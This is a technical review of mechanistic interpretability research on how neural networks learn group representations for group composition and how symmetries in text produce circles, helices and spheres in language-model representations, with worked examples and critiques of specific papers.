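A simplified version of the problem shows why irreps of different dimensions might appear together. Suppose the score of c depends only on abc⁻¹, and we fix the sum of the squared scores instead of the size of the weights. In S₃, the trace in the two-dimensional irrep gives the right answer a score of 2 and the others −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer leads the next-highest score by 2, and the squares add up to 6, so the ratio of the lead to the square root of that sum is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Twice the trace plus the sign gives the right answer 5 and all the others −1, which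 raises the ratio to 6/√30, or about 1.10, the highest possible. In any finite group, the best scores under this constraint combine the traces of every irrep except the trivial one, each weighted by its dimension.

Trained networks often use far fewer irreducible representations. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 relied on five of 56 frequencies. One possible reason is that penalising weights differs from penalising scores. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum or get stuck elsewhere, as it apparently did in some of the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain. We can't determine which of these explanations is right from a theorem about the best solution.

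### Following one neuron through training

He, Wang and colleagues, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, follow gradient descent for an arbitrary finite group. Their network has one hidden layer of M neurons, which square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. The score of answer c is

(s/M) Σ U(c)(L(a) + R(b))², summed over the neurons.

L, R and U are functions on the group that differ for each neuron, and s is a scale. In the first stage of training, s is fixed at a small value while L, R and U change but keep length 1. In the second stage, L, R and U stay fixed and only s changes.

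When the scores are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. The loss is then approximately a constant minus the sum, over all input pairs, of the difference between the right answer's score and the average score. This approximation is linear in the scores, so each neuron contributes a separate term and trains independently of the others.

A neuron's term is Σ (U(ab) − Ū)(L(a) + R(b))², where Ū is the average of U, and training makes it as large as possible. Expanding the square gives L(a)², R(b)² and 2L(a)R(b). For a fixed a, the product ab runs through the whole group as b varies, so the values of U(ab) − Ū add up to zero and the L(a)² part vanishes. The R(b)² part vanishes for the same reason. What remains is

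2 Σ L(a)R(b)(U(ab) − Ū).

For a cyclic group, suppose L, R and U are cosine waves, with input phases φ and φ′ for L and R and output phase ψ for U. If their frequencies differ, the sum is zero. If all three have the same frequency, the sum is proportional to cos(φ + φ′ − ψ), which is largest when ψ = φ + φ′. When φ = φ′, the sum is therefore largest when the output phase is twice the input phase, as researchers had observed in trained networks.

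For a general group, the group Fourier transform turns the sum into

Σ d · trace(Û(ρ)* R̂(ρ) L̂(ρ)), summed over the nontrivial irreps ρ,

up to a constant factor, where d is the dimension of ρ, hats mark Fourier coefficients and * is the conjugate transpose. No term mixes two irreps. They still compete, because L, R and U have fixed lengths, and whatever one irrep gains the others must lose.

### Why one irrep wins

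Suppose a neuron uses two frequencies, whose strengths x₁ and x₂ are the same in L, R and U. If the phases match and x₁² + x₂² = 1, the neuron's term is proportional to E = x₁³ + x₂³. E is about 0.71 when the two strengths are equal and 1 when the neuron uses only one frequency.

Gradient descent changes each strength at a rate proportional to xₖ² − Exₖ. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, E is 0.728, so the larger strength grows at a rate of 0.058 and the smaller one shrinks at 0.077. The ratio x₁/x₂ keeps increasing as long as x₁ is larger, so an exactly even split is an unstable equilibrium.

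He and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Under the simplified training just described, with probability 1 over the random start, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irrep and its complex conjugate, which real-valued weights always use together. The proof classifies every equilibrium and shows that all the others either have a direction in which the neuron's term increases or attract only a set of starting points with probability zero.

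In an irrep of dimension greater than 1, the Fourier coefficients are matrices, and by the theorem all three end up with rank one. This happens because a d × d matrix is a sum of up to d rank-one pieces and, as in the competition between frequencies, a neuron does better by concentrating its strength in one piece than by splitting it among several.

This gives almost exactly the neurons that Wu and colleagues had extracted from trained networks. If ρ has real matrices that preserve lengths, three rank-one coefficients that satisfy the theorem's alignment conditions give

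L(a) = p·ρ(a)r, R(b) = r·ρ(b)q and U(c) = p·ρ(c)q,

up to positive factors, for some vectors p, q and r. Reversing the sign of q gives their formulas. But in their account p and q also come from a ρ-set, and all neurons in a circuit share the same r. The theorem doesn't imply either, because it treats each neuron separately.

With squaring neurons, such a set may be unnecessary. If p, q and r are independent and point in all directions equally often, the squared terms average to zero, and the average of L(a)R(b)U(c) is the character of ρ at abc⁻¹ divided by d³. Many such neurons together would compute the trace scores without any neuron multiplying two matrices.

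For their main experiments, He and colleagues chose a non-commutative group with 21 elements. Its irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the two three-dimensional ones are complex conjugates. Each of the 20 strongest neurons settled on one pair of conjugate irreps, and its matrices approached rank one. The network reached perfect accuracy, but this was measured on pairs it had trained on.

### What the proof assumes

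The setting differs from the earlier experiments in several ways:

- The network trains on the complete multiplication table. With no pairs left to test it on, the theorem says nothing about generalisation or grokking.
- The scores stay small while the neurons choose their irreps, and the proof replaces the loss with its approximation for small scores.
- Training follows a continuous path instead of taking steps, and it adjusts directions and scale in separate stages.
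- The neurons square their inputs, and there is no weight decay. Earlier work on modular addition found similar features with ReLU.

The theorem describes what happens after unlimited time, but the proof that the exact and simplified paths stay close covers only a finite time, which gets longer as s gets smaller. If s is small enough, a neuron will therefore get near its predicted state under the exact loss, but this doesn't show that it will stay there forever.

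Learning one irrep per neuron also doesn't guarantee that the whole network gives correct answers. In the second stage, the scale grows at least logarithmically and the loss goes to zero if the correct answer already has the highest score for every input pair. He et al. prove that this condition holds for very wide networks on commutative groups whose nontrivial irreps all differ from their conjugates, such as cyclic groups of odd order. For other groups, they have only experiments.

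In the commutative case, both inputs share one embedding. The correct answer, a + b, then scores 2 units, but a + a and b + b also score 1 each. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the correct answer, 1, scores 2, the answers 4 and 3 each score 1, and the other two score 0. The extra peaks come from the squares L(a)² and R(b)², which no longer average out when the two inputs have the same phase.

### Which irreps win?

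For the commutative groups covered by the proof, every nontrivial irrep is equally likely to become dominant in a neuron, and the phases are spread evenly. Each neuron's dominant irrep is determined independently while the scores are small, so we can estimate how many frequencies a network will miss. With 512 neurons and the 56 frequencies of C₁₁₃, the chance that a particular frequency has no neuron is (55/56)⁵¹², or about 1 in 10,000, so the network will almost certainly use all 56. This matches McCracken and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, but not their other networks or the transformer with five frequencies.

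He and colleagues compare the choice to a lottery, in which the irrep with the largest initial coefficients wins. They prove this for the case where all the phases already match. They also prove that the phases of a single irrep come to match exponentially fast if the competition between irreps is already over. In ordinary training, the phases are still changing while the irreps compete, so an irrep that starts with large coefficients but badly mismatched phases might lose.

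For non-commutative groups, no theorem gives the odds that a neuron learns a particular irrep. In experiments on S₄, neurons learned larger irreps more often, even though a smaller irrep can make a neuron's term larger. The maximum for an irrep of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d, or 1/√(2d) if the irrep differs from its conjugate. He et al. attribute the experimental result to random initialization. On average, a random function on S₄ has 1/24 of its squared norm in the sign irrep and 9/24 in each three-dimensional irrep, so the three-dimensional irreps have a head start.

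This explanation doesn't fit the S₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues. The six-dimensional irrep of S₅ accounts for 36 of the 120 dimensions, yet none of their 50 runs learned it, while most learned the one-dimensional sign irrep. Those networks had ReLU neurons and were trained with weight decay on only 40% of the table, and any of these differences could have changed which irreps they were likely to learn. Wu and colleagues suggested that a head start can also matter less when a complete circuit needs many neurons. The proofs cover individual neurons that don't interact, but the choice in an ordinary network may depend on which irreps work well together.

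### Sequences and the order of learning

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues analyse a setting in which neurons do affect one another. The network receives k group elements and must predict their product. Each element g is input as a vector x_g, made by permuting the entries of one fixed *encoding vector* x according to g. If x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each element gets its own coordinate, as in the other experiments.

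A linear network can't do this if the entries of x sum to zero but are not all zero. If we fix the first element and average over the second, the product runs through the whole group, so its average encoding is zero. A linear network therefore can't use the first element to predict the product, and the same is true of every other element. Marchetti and colleagues use two-layer networks whose activation function is a polynomial of degree k, which can multiply k inputs.

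If the initial weights are close enough to zero, the network provably learns one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on the Fourier transform of x. At first, nearly all neurons are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron's weights slowly turn toward the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. When some neurons become active, they quickly remove part of the error, and the weights of the dormant neurons then turn toward what is left. The loss therefore has long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

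In the analysis by He and colleagues, small random differences determine which irrep each neuron learns, independently of the other neurons. In the second analysis, the way the data encode the group affects the order in which the whole network learns irreps. The results don't contradict each other, since the second analysis uses squared error, vanishing initial weights and a learning rate that varies from neuron to neuron. Together, they show that the group alone doesn't determine which irreps are learned.

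### Can we compute the destination in advance?

Jeong and colleagues study what solution an ordinary network moves toward during the long delay before grokking. They trained ReLU networks with weight decay on 40% of the S₅ multiplication table. All twenty runs had memorised the training pairs by step 390, but the median run reached 95% test accuracy only at step 64,050.

Each embedding coordinate is a function on the group, so it lies in a 120-dimensional space. Renaming the inputs by multiplying a on the left by one group element and b on the right by another leaves the task essentially unchanged. Jeong and colleagues prove that a projection onto a subspace respects both kinds of renaming only if the subspace consists of complete blocks, each containing everything that belongs to one irrep. (Complex irreps must come with their conjugates.) The group's characters give a formula for each block:

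P = (d/|G|) Σ χ̄(g)R(g), summed over all g in G,

where χ̄ is the complex conjugate of the character and R(g) is the matrix that moves each element h to gh.

They call a set of complete blocks a *right subspace* if it distinguishes all the group elements. The sign irrep doesn't qualify because it gives the same value to all 60 even permutations. The smallest right subspaces for S₅ have 16 dimensions and belong to the two four-dimensional irreps. Complete blocks are consistent with the rank-one theorem because neurons with different rank-one matrices can fill a block together.

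Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when they intervene:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Restrict the embeddings to a smallest right subspace | median grokking step falls from 64,050 to 150 |
| Start closer to a random subspace of the same size | no speedup |
| Rotate the embeddings toward the right subspace at step 5,000 | delay 2.2 times shorter |
| Make the same rotation at step 30,000 | delay 1.4 times shorter |

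At a random start, about 13% (16/120) of the embedding's squared norm lies in the right subspace. Runs that started with a larger share α had a shorter delay. Of the five formulas that Jeong and colleagues preregistered and compared, the best was t₀ + Cα⁻ᵖ. When fitted only to runs with a modified start, it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the unmodified runs, an error of 1.4%.

Jeong and colleagues also predicted an accuracy limit for networks restricted to blocks that can't distinguish all elements. For example, a network that receives only the sign of each permutation can at best guess among the 60 permutations with the right sign, so its accuracy over the full table can't exceed 1/60. Across 163 combinations of group, task and blocks, the networks levelled off an average of 3% from the predicted limit. This confirms the counting but is little evidence about how training works, because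 no network with the same restriction could exceed the limit. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a search depends on the timing results.

Runs without any intervention give more direct evidence. At step 10,000, the sign irrep, which can't solve the task, accounted for 96% of the part of the scores that follows the group's structure. A four-dimensional irrep grew later, and by the end of training its block contained a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared size.

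But the networks could generalise without getting that close. The median was 54.5% when they reached 95% test accuracy, and eight of the twenty runs generalised fully despite stopping between 33% and 58%. This makes it hard to say when the search has succeeded. Under other optimisers, networks memorised and generalised at almost the same time, so there was no long delay to explain, although starting in the right subspace still sped up learning.

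The prediction was also not quite complete, because the theory allows either four-dimensional irrep but training found the same one in all twenty runs. That irrep underlies the coset circuits found by earlier reverse engineering. Jeong and colleagues don't know why training favored it. When they raised the other irrep's initial share to 15%, training found that one in three of ten runs, and at 18% it did so in all ten. Chughtai and colleagues had sometimes seen training find the other irrep without such a change, so the preference may depend on the training setup. S₅ also has larger irreps that distinguish all its elements, and the symmetry argument doesn't require training to favor the smallest.

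Finding the right subspace requires knowing the group and how it acts on the inputs. Jeong and colleagues find that their projection works no better than one onto a random subspace when an ordinary encoder first transforms the inputs. The projection is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

Random choices of training pairs changed the length of the delay but not the subspace. Carefully chosen pairs can matter much more, at least for a different learning method. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) studies a method that repeatedly fits the data and then reweights the input directions by how strongly they affect its predictions. When trained on addition modulo 61 with every pair except those of the form (a, a), the method got 0% of the missing pairs right. With one more pair removed at random, one version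 of the method reached 98%.

Swapping a and b in every pair left the original training set unchanged, and removing a single pair broke this symmetry. Removing pairs together with their mirror images did not help. Tomàs and colleagues did not test networks trained by gradient descent, and a random 40% of the table will almost never have such a symmetry. Still, theorems about the complete table can't show effects of this kind.

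### Two open problems

Levine states the question of which irreps training finds as a precise problem, MAIS-05. The setting is a finite group and a network with one hidden layer of fixed width. The weights start as Gaussian random values, and training is continuous gradient descent on cross-entropy with weight decay. The irreps that appear in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. The problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay.

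The theorem of He and colleagues for the commutative case solves a simpler version of this problem, in which each neuron settles on a representation independently and there is no weight decay. A full solution would have to handle neurons that compete to reduce the same error. It would also have to explain the results that Chughtai and colleagues tabulated from their runs.

The other problem, MAIS-06, is whether the simplest exact solutions for modular addition must use single frequencies. Here, a solution is simpler if it has a smaller *local learning coefficient*, λ. This is the exponent in the rate at which the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks, roughly like ε^λ, as ε shrinks. A small λ means that many nearby settings are almost as good. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂², they form a cross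 around the two axes, whose area shrinks more slowly, and λ at the centre is 1/2.

Consider a network with at least 2p − 1 hidden neurons, where p is odd. Each neuron adds two learned numbers, one for each input, and squares the sum. The network is trained to output 1 for a + b and 0 for every other answer, by minimising the squared error over all p² input pairs. Some exact solutions have one frequency per neuron. Among the exact solutions in a closed ball that contains one of these, must every solution with the smallest λ also have one frequency per neuron, ignoring neurons that contribute nothing? The first interesting case is p = 5 with nine neurons, for which Levine suggests using computer algebra.

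If the answer is yes, then we can interpret the solutions that are simplest in this geometric sense in terms of irreps. That alone would not explain why gradient descent finds them. The theorem that learning tends towards a small λ applies to Bayesian learning, which weights every parameter setting by how well it fits the data, and nobody has shown that the same is true of gradient descent.

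## Do symmetries in text explain the shapes found in language models?

A network trained on a group's multiplication table has the group in its training data, whereas a language model is trained only on text, with no labels marking the months as a cycle. The language model's activations for the twelve months still lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, much like the number embeddings of a network trained on modular addition.

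### Circles, curves and helices

Lee and colleagues credit the discovery of the circles to Engels and colleagues and to Modell and colleagues, who found them for weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition problems on a helix, which combines circular motion with steady progress along an axis. Historical years lie on a long, rippled curve. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2 and Pythia.

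These shapes fit only some versions of the linear representation hypothesis. When the months lie on a circle, the step from January to February points the opposite way from the step from July to August, so adding the same steering vector cannot advance every month by one. A 30-degree rotation of the plane, which is a linear map, does this.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles, curves and maps to one property of text. For example, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, and hardly at all on which months they are.

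### Four seasons

Their derivation concerns word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model in which each word has one fixed vector. Training uses only the frequencies with which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together in a short window of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The important quantity is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

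The measure is zero when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive when more often, and negative when less often. It is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)).

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec, a standard embedding method, approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce M. If the vectors have too few dimensions for an exact fit, word2vec keeps the parts of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector v of M assigns a number v(i) to each word i so that Mv = λv. If v has length 1 and λ is positive, word i has the coordinate √λ · v(i) along the axis for v.

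Suppose the entry of M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, moved one place to the right, so M is equivariant under cyclic shifts of the seasons, which form the group C₄. Each complex irrep of C₄ occurs exactly once among lists of four numbers, so by Schur's lemma M can only multiply each one by a number. The eigenvectors are therefore the Fourier modes, whatever the three values in the table are. Only the eigenvalues depend on the values:

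| Pattern over the seasons | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 put spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie in order around a circle. The shape is a circle because the symmetry forces the two eigenvalues to be equal. The last pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount. This bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers who found the same shape for the months call a Pringle.

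Even when the text is perfectly symmetric, the circle's roundness depends on the training procedure as well as the text. Word2vec trains two tables of vectors, one for words and one for their contexts, and only the dot products between the tables matter. As with queries and keys, we can stretch the circle into an ellipse in one table if we compensate in the other. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two tables start balanced in a way that gradient descent preserves.

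### Months, years and maps

The same argument works for any number of words spaced evenly around a cycle. To predict which waves will be largest, we need to know how co-occurrence falls off with distance. In Wikipedia, it falls off roughly exponentially for both months and years, like exp(−|Δ|/σ) for an interval Δ and a constant σ. A wave that oscillates at rate k then has a size proportional to

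√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)).

Slow waves are therefore larger than fast ones, so a plot of the two main axes shows a plain circle, and ripples appear when a third axis is added.

Years don't wrap around, so M is not a shifted copy of itself at the ends. Karkada and colleagues solve this case separately and find that the coordinates are still sine and cosine waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers and the curve is open.

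The waves also explain why linear probes can read dates and places. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in an ordinary Fourier series, so a probe can combine them to recover the year, or to recover the latitude even from a strongly curved map. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe with r components shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for time and 1/√r for maps.

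### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and compared them with their formulas and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Months formed circles and years formed rippled curves in all three. For the 48 contiguous US states, which don't lie on a regular grid, they computed the predicted patterns numerically from distances alone. Both Gemma and a related text-embedding model showed similar slow waves across the map.

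Most of these comparisons are visual. Karkada and colleagues also say their formulas usually get the absolute size of the waves wrong, because the simple theory assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. The relative sizes and the frequencies fit better.

The exceptions are good evidence for the link between text and geometry, because the shapes are distorted where the symmetry fails. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes. In Gemma, "May" is also out of place when it appears on its own, but after "The month of the year is", the distortion fades over successive layers. A theory of fixed word vectors can't explain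 this change, because the change depends on context.

In the most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues overwrote the entries of M for pairs of months with the value expected by chance, then recomputed the word embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the correct order when the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions. In the abstract, they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they changed M directly.

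The proposed explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The months' positions can therefore be worked out from how often each month appears near such words, even without any direct information about pairs of months. If N words are seasonal, the eigenvalues of the main waves grow in proportion to N, while the number of overwritten entries stays at 144. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps the large patterns and is mostly unaffected by the overwritten entries. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

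The circle doesn't depend on a few exact co-occurrence counts, so the theory is more robust than the seasons example suggests. But the test only changed a matrix; nobody removed sentences from a corpus and trained a language model on the rest. The idea that Gemma's circle has the same cause is an inference from its similar shape.

### From cycles to any group

The seasons example used only the fact that M doesn't change when the same element of C₄ moves both words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any finite group G, assuming that the words correspond one to one to the elements of G and that M is invariant in the same way. The entry of M for the words g and h then depends only on g⁻¹h, so we can write it as C(g⁻¹h) for some function C on G.

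Take an irrep ρ of dimension d, and let Ĉ(ρ) = Σ C(k)ρ(k), summed over the group. Let u be an eigenvector of this d × d matrix with eigenvalue λ. Substituting h = gk gives

Σ C(g⁻¹h)ρ(h)u = Σ C(k)ρ(g)ρ(k)u = ρ(g)Ĉ(ρ)u = λρ(g)u,

where the first sum is over h and the second over k. So each coordinate of ρ(g)u, as g runs through the group, is an eigenvector of M. The word embeddings therefore consist of entries of irreps' matrices in a suitable basis, scaled by √(λd/|G|). For a cyclic group, these are the sine and cosine waves again.

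The group action alone can't separate the d copies of a d-dimensional irrep, but here information from the text can. Each eigenvector u of Ĉ(ρ) picks out one copy, and copies with different eigenvalues have different sizes in the embedding.

Suppose we make the stronger assumption that C takes the same value at g and at aga⁻¹ for every a in the group, which Storan and colleagues regard as the natural version of "depends only on distance". Then Ĉ(ρ) commutes with every ρ(a), so by Schur's lemma it is a multiple of the identity, and all d copies have the same size. The assumption always holds in a commutative group, because aga⁻¹ equals g. It can fail in other groups, as it does for musical chords.

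### Bach's chords

Western music has 24 major and minor triads, its basic three-note chords. Transposition moves a chord up by some number of semitones, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Together these operations form the dihedral group D₁₂, the symmetries of a regular 12-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one operation in the group takes the first to the second.

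Storan and colleagues computed M for the triads in 371 chorales by Bach and averaged the entries that should be equal under the symmetry. The averaged matrix has 19 free numbers instead of 300 and explains 82% of the variation in the original. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The simple consequence of Schur's lemma, which makes the stronger assumption that the copies of an irrep have equal size, explains only 43.5%, so it fits this music much worse than the general theorem does.

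The strongest pattern belongs to a two-dimensional irrep in which each semitone turns the plane by 150 degrees. A fifth, the interval from C to G, is seven semitones, so it turns the plane by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the twelve major chords form the circle of fifths. The minor chords form a second circle with the same radius. Earlier researchers had found the circle of fifths in embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs, but had not derived it from a symmetry.

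The next table shows how well the predictions of Storan and colleagues match the measured positions. A match of 1 means every word or chord points in exactly the predicted direction. The last column gives the average match after shuffling the labels.

| Words and source | Symmetry | Match | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, Wikipedia text | cyclic shifts | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Triads, Bach chorales | transposition and inversion | 0.98 | 0.40 |
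| Triads, ChordBERT activations | transposition and inversion | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Sky objects, Mistral Large 2 activations | rotations of the sphere | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Sky objects, four star guides | rotations of the sphere | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The match of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Storan and colleagues derived the prediction and the embedding from the same matrix, once with averaging and once without, and rotated one to fit the other. If averaging changes the matrix only a little, the main patterns will usually agree. They acknowledge that the result follows from the theorem once the symmetry is established.

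A better test is to predict the embeddings of chorales that weren't used to build the matrix. An averaged matrix from 12 chorales did this with a match of 0.89. Without averaging, it took about 50 chorales to do as well. The theorem also doesn't cover ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. Its match of 0.91 is for layer 3, which Storan and colleagues chose because the relevant irrep was prominent there.

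The symmetry in real text is only rough, as the months show. Averaging over cyclic shifts explains 87% of their co-occurrences in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, filtered to remove most uses of "may" as a verb. If the symmetry were exact, the two largest eigenvalues would be equal, but they are 2.17 and 1.59. Coordinates scale with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the months lie on something closer to an ellipse than a circle, about 17% longer than it is wide.

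### Stars on a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that several large language models place 188 stars, constellations and other sky objects on a sphere. The relevant group is the infinite group of rotations in three dimensions. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory of Storan and colleagues predicts that the embedding consists of spherical harmonics, the sphere's analogue of sine and cosine waves.

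Spherical harmonics come in degrees, with 2ℓ + 1 of them for degree ℓ. The three of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z, which reproduce the sphere. The five of degree 2 are products such as xy and yz. A plain sphere would have only degree 1, so the theory predicts more structure than the original discovery. In the activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the degree-2 patterns also matched the true positions, with a score of 0.73 compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models had strong patterns roughly in order of degree. One of the others, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little of the structure.

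This supports the claim about the model's geometry, but the evidence linking that geometry to text is weak. In the general Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence was unrelated to distance in the sky. Storan and colleagues then tested 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close in the sky tended to appear together more often than chance. At their threshold, about one book in 24 would pass by luck, so the four are probably real exceptions. But selecting books by this correlation is nearly the same as selecting them for the degree-1 pattern, so the match of 0.55 partly reflects the selection.

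They estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give embeddings as good as the model's activations, and they find it plausible that a large model was trained on that much. This could be true, but the model may also have learned the positions from catalogues of coordinates, and the prompts were about closeness in the sky, which could have brought the geometry out. The months are a much stronger case because their symmetry appears in ordinary text.

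### Fourier peaks are not enough

Peaks in the Fourier spectrum of number embeddings can be weak evidence about what a model has learned. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed the Fourier transform of the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. The spectrum had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, from old word embeddings to current language models. The spectrum of how often each number occurs in text had the same peaks, so they can arise without a model.

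A peak at period 2 requires only that the embeddings of even and odd numbers differ on average, so a linear probe may still be unable to tell them apart. For example, suppose each number n from 0 to 999 is embedded as n/2 if it is even and (n + 1)/2 if it is odd. The average is 1 higher for odd numbers, which gives a component at period 2. But the even numbers map to 0 through 499 and the odd numbers to 1 through 500, so the two sets overlap almost completely and the best threshold classifies only 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly. Fu and colleagues prove that some power at a period is necessary for a linear probe to read the remainder after division by that period, but no amount is sufficient.

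Even in trained models, more Fourier power at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but linear probes for the last digit were at chance on it. On the transformer they scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

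Unlike Karkada and colleagues, they also altered the text and trained new models on it. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the peaks. Whether probes could read the remainders also depended on the nearby words and other numbers, the architecture and the optimiser.

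Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from a spectrum. That is a little unfair, since their study of the 113-number transformer also relied on ablations. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) also uses ablations, and finds that models trained on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages still work when only the mean and five Fourier components of a layer's activations are kept. Performance collapses when only those five components are removed.

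### What month is six months after August?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does not turn the circle of months half way round, as the earlier results might suggest.

They asked the model questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as ordinary sums. For steps of at most one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. To locate the computation, they searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that each carry one piece of information. For example, they replaced the part of the activation that carries the month in "two months after April" with the same part from "six months after October". If the subspace is right, the model should answer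 "December".

At the last token, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after it, swaps of the input month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but the answer could now be swapped. The neurons in layer 18 therefore seem to combine the two inputs. Feucht and colleagues repeated Engels and colleagues' search for circles and found the month circle throughout the layers at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the addition takes place, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

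They then moved activations between tasks:

- From "6+8=" into a question about months. The model should name February, the month that 14 reduces to. Across the three cyclic tasks, the predicted answer came out at least 40% of the time, and for months this was about as good as the model's normal accuracy.
- From "six months after August" into a sum. The model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never named a month.

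The second experiment is hard to reconcile with a circle of period 12. On such a circle, 3 and 15 are the same point, since both stand for March, but the model output different numbers for questions with these two sums.

The model uses circles for the addition, but with the periods of decimal numbers, mainly 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary sums only. They could make the model answer "June" instead of "July" to "four months after March" by using the probes to change the sum from 7 to 6. They had to exaggerate the circles tenfold for this, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully control the later layers. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for all the tasks, in separate groups for different periods.

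These periods may also explain the extra 100. All six divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit when it adds months or hours, because the sums are small.

Kantamneni and Tegmark had already linked circles with decimal periods to ordinary addition, and Feucht and colleagues show that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, reuses them for calendar arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues cite both Engels and Feucht as evidence that language models use Fourier structure for addition. In Llama-3.1-8B that is true of the decimal circles, but the symmetry of the calendar predicts different circles. A theory can correctly explain why the months lie on a circle even if the model doesn't add by rotating that circle.

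The month circle could still help the model turn "August" into 8 or 14 into "February". The experiments don't settle this, and they cover only one model. Turning a number into a month does seem difficult for the model. When it gave wrong answers to questions such as "twenty months after October", moving its activation into an addition problem revealed the correct total, 30 in this example, in 63% of cases.

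### Steering along a curve

A shape can also matter to later layers without being part of an addition algorithm. On the circle of seasons, a straight line from spring to autumn passes through the centre, which doesn't represent any season. If later layers work properly only for points near the circle, steering along that line should produce odd outputs near the midpoint.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds this effect in a language model's predictions about numbers. Some activations produce predictions that follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The aim is to move the mean to 500 without changing the width. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 brings the mean to 500 but makes the predictions far too spread out. Steering along the curve formed by the activations for intermediate means preserves the width.

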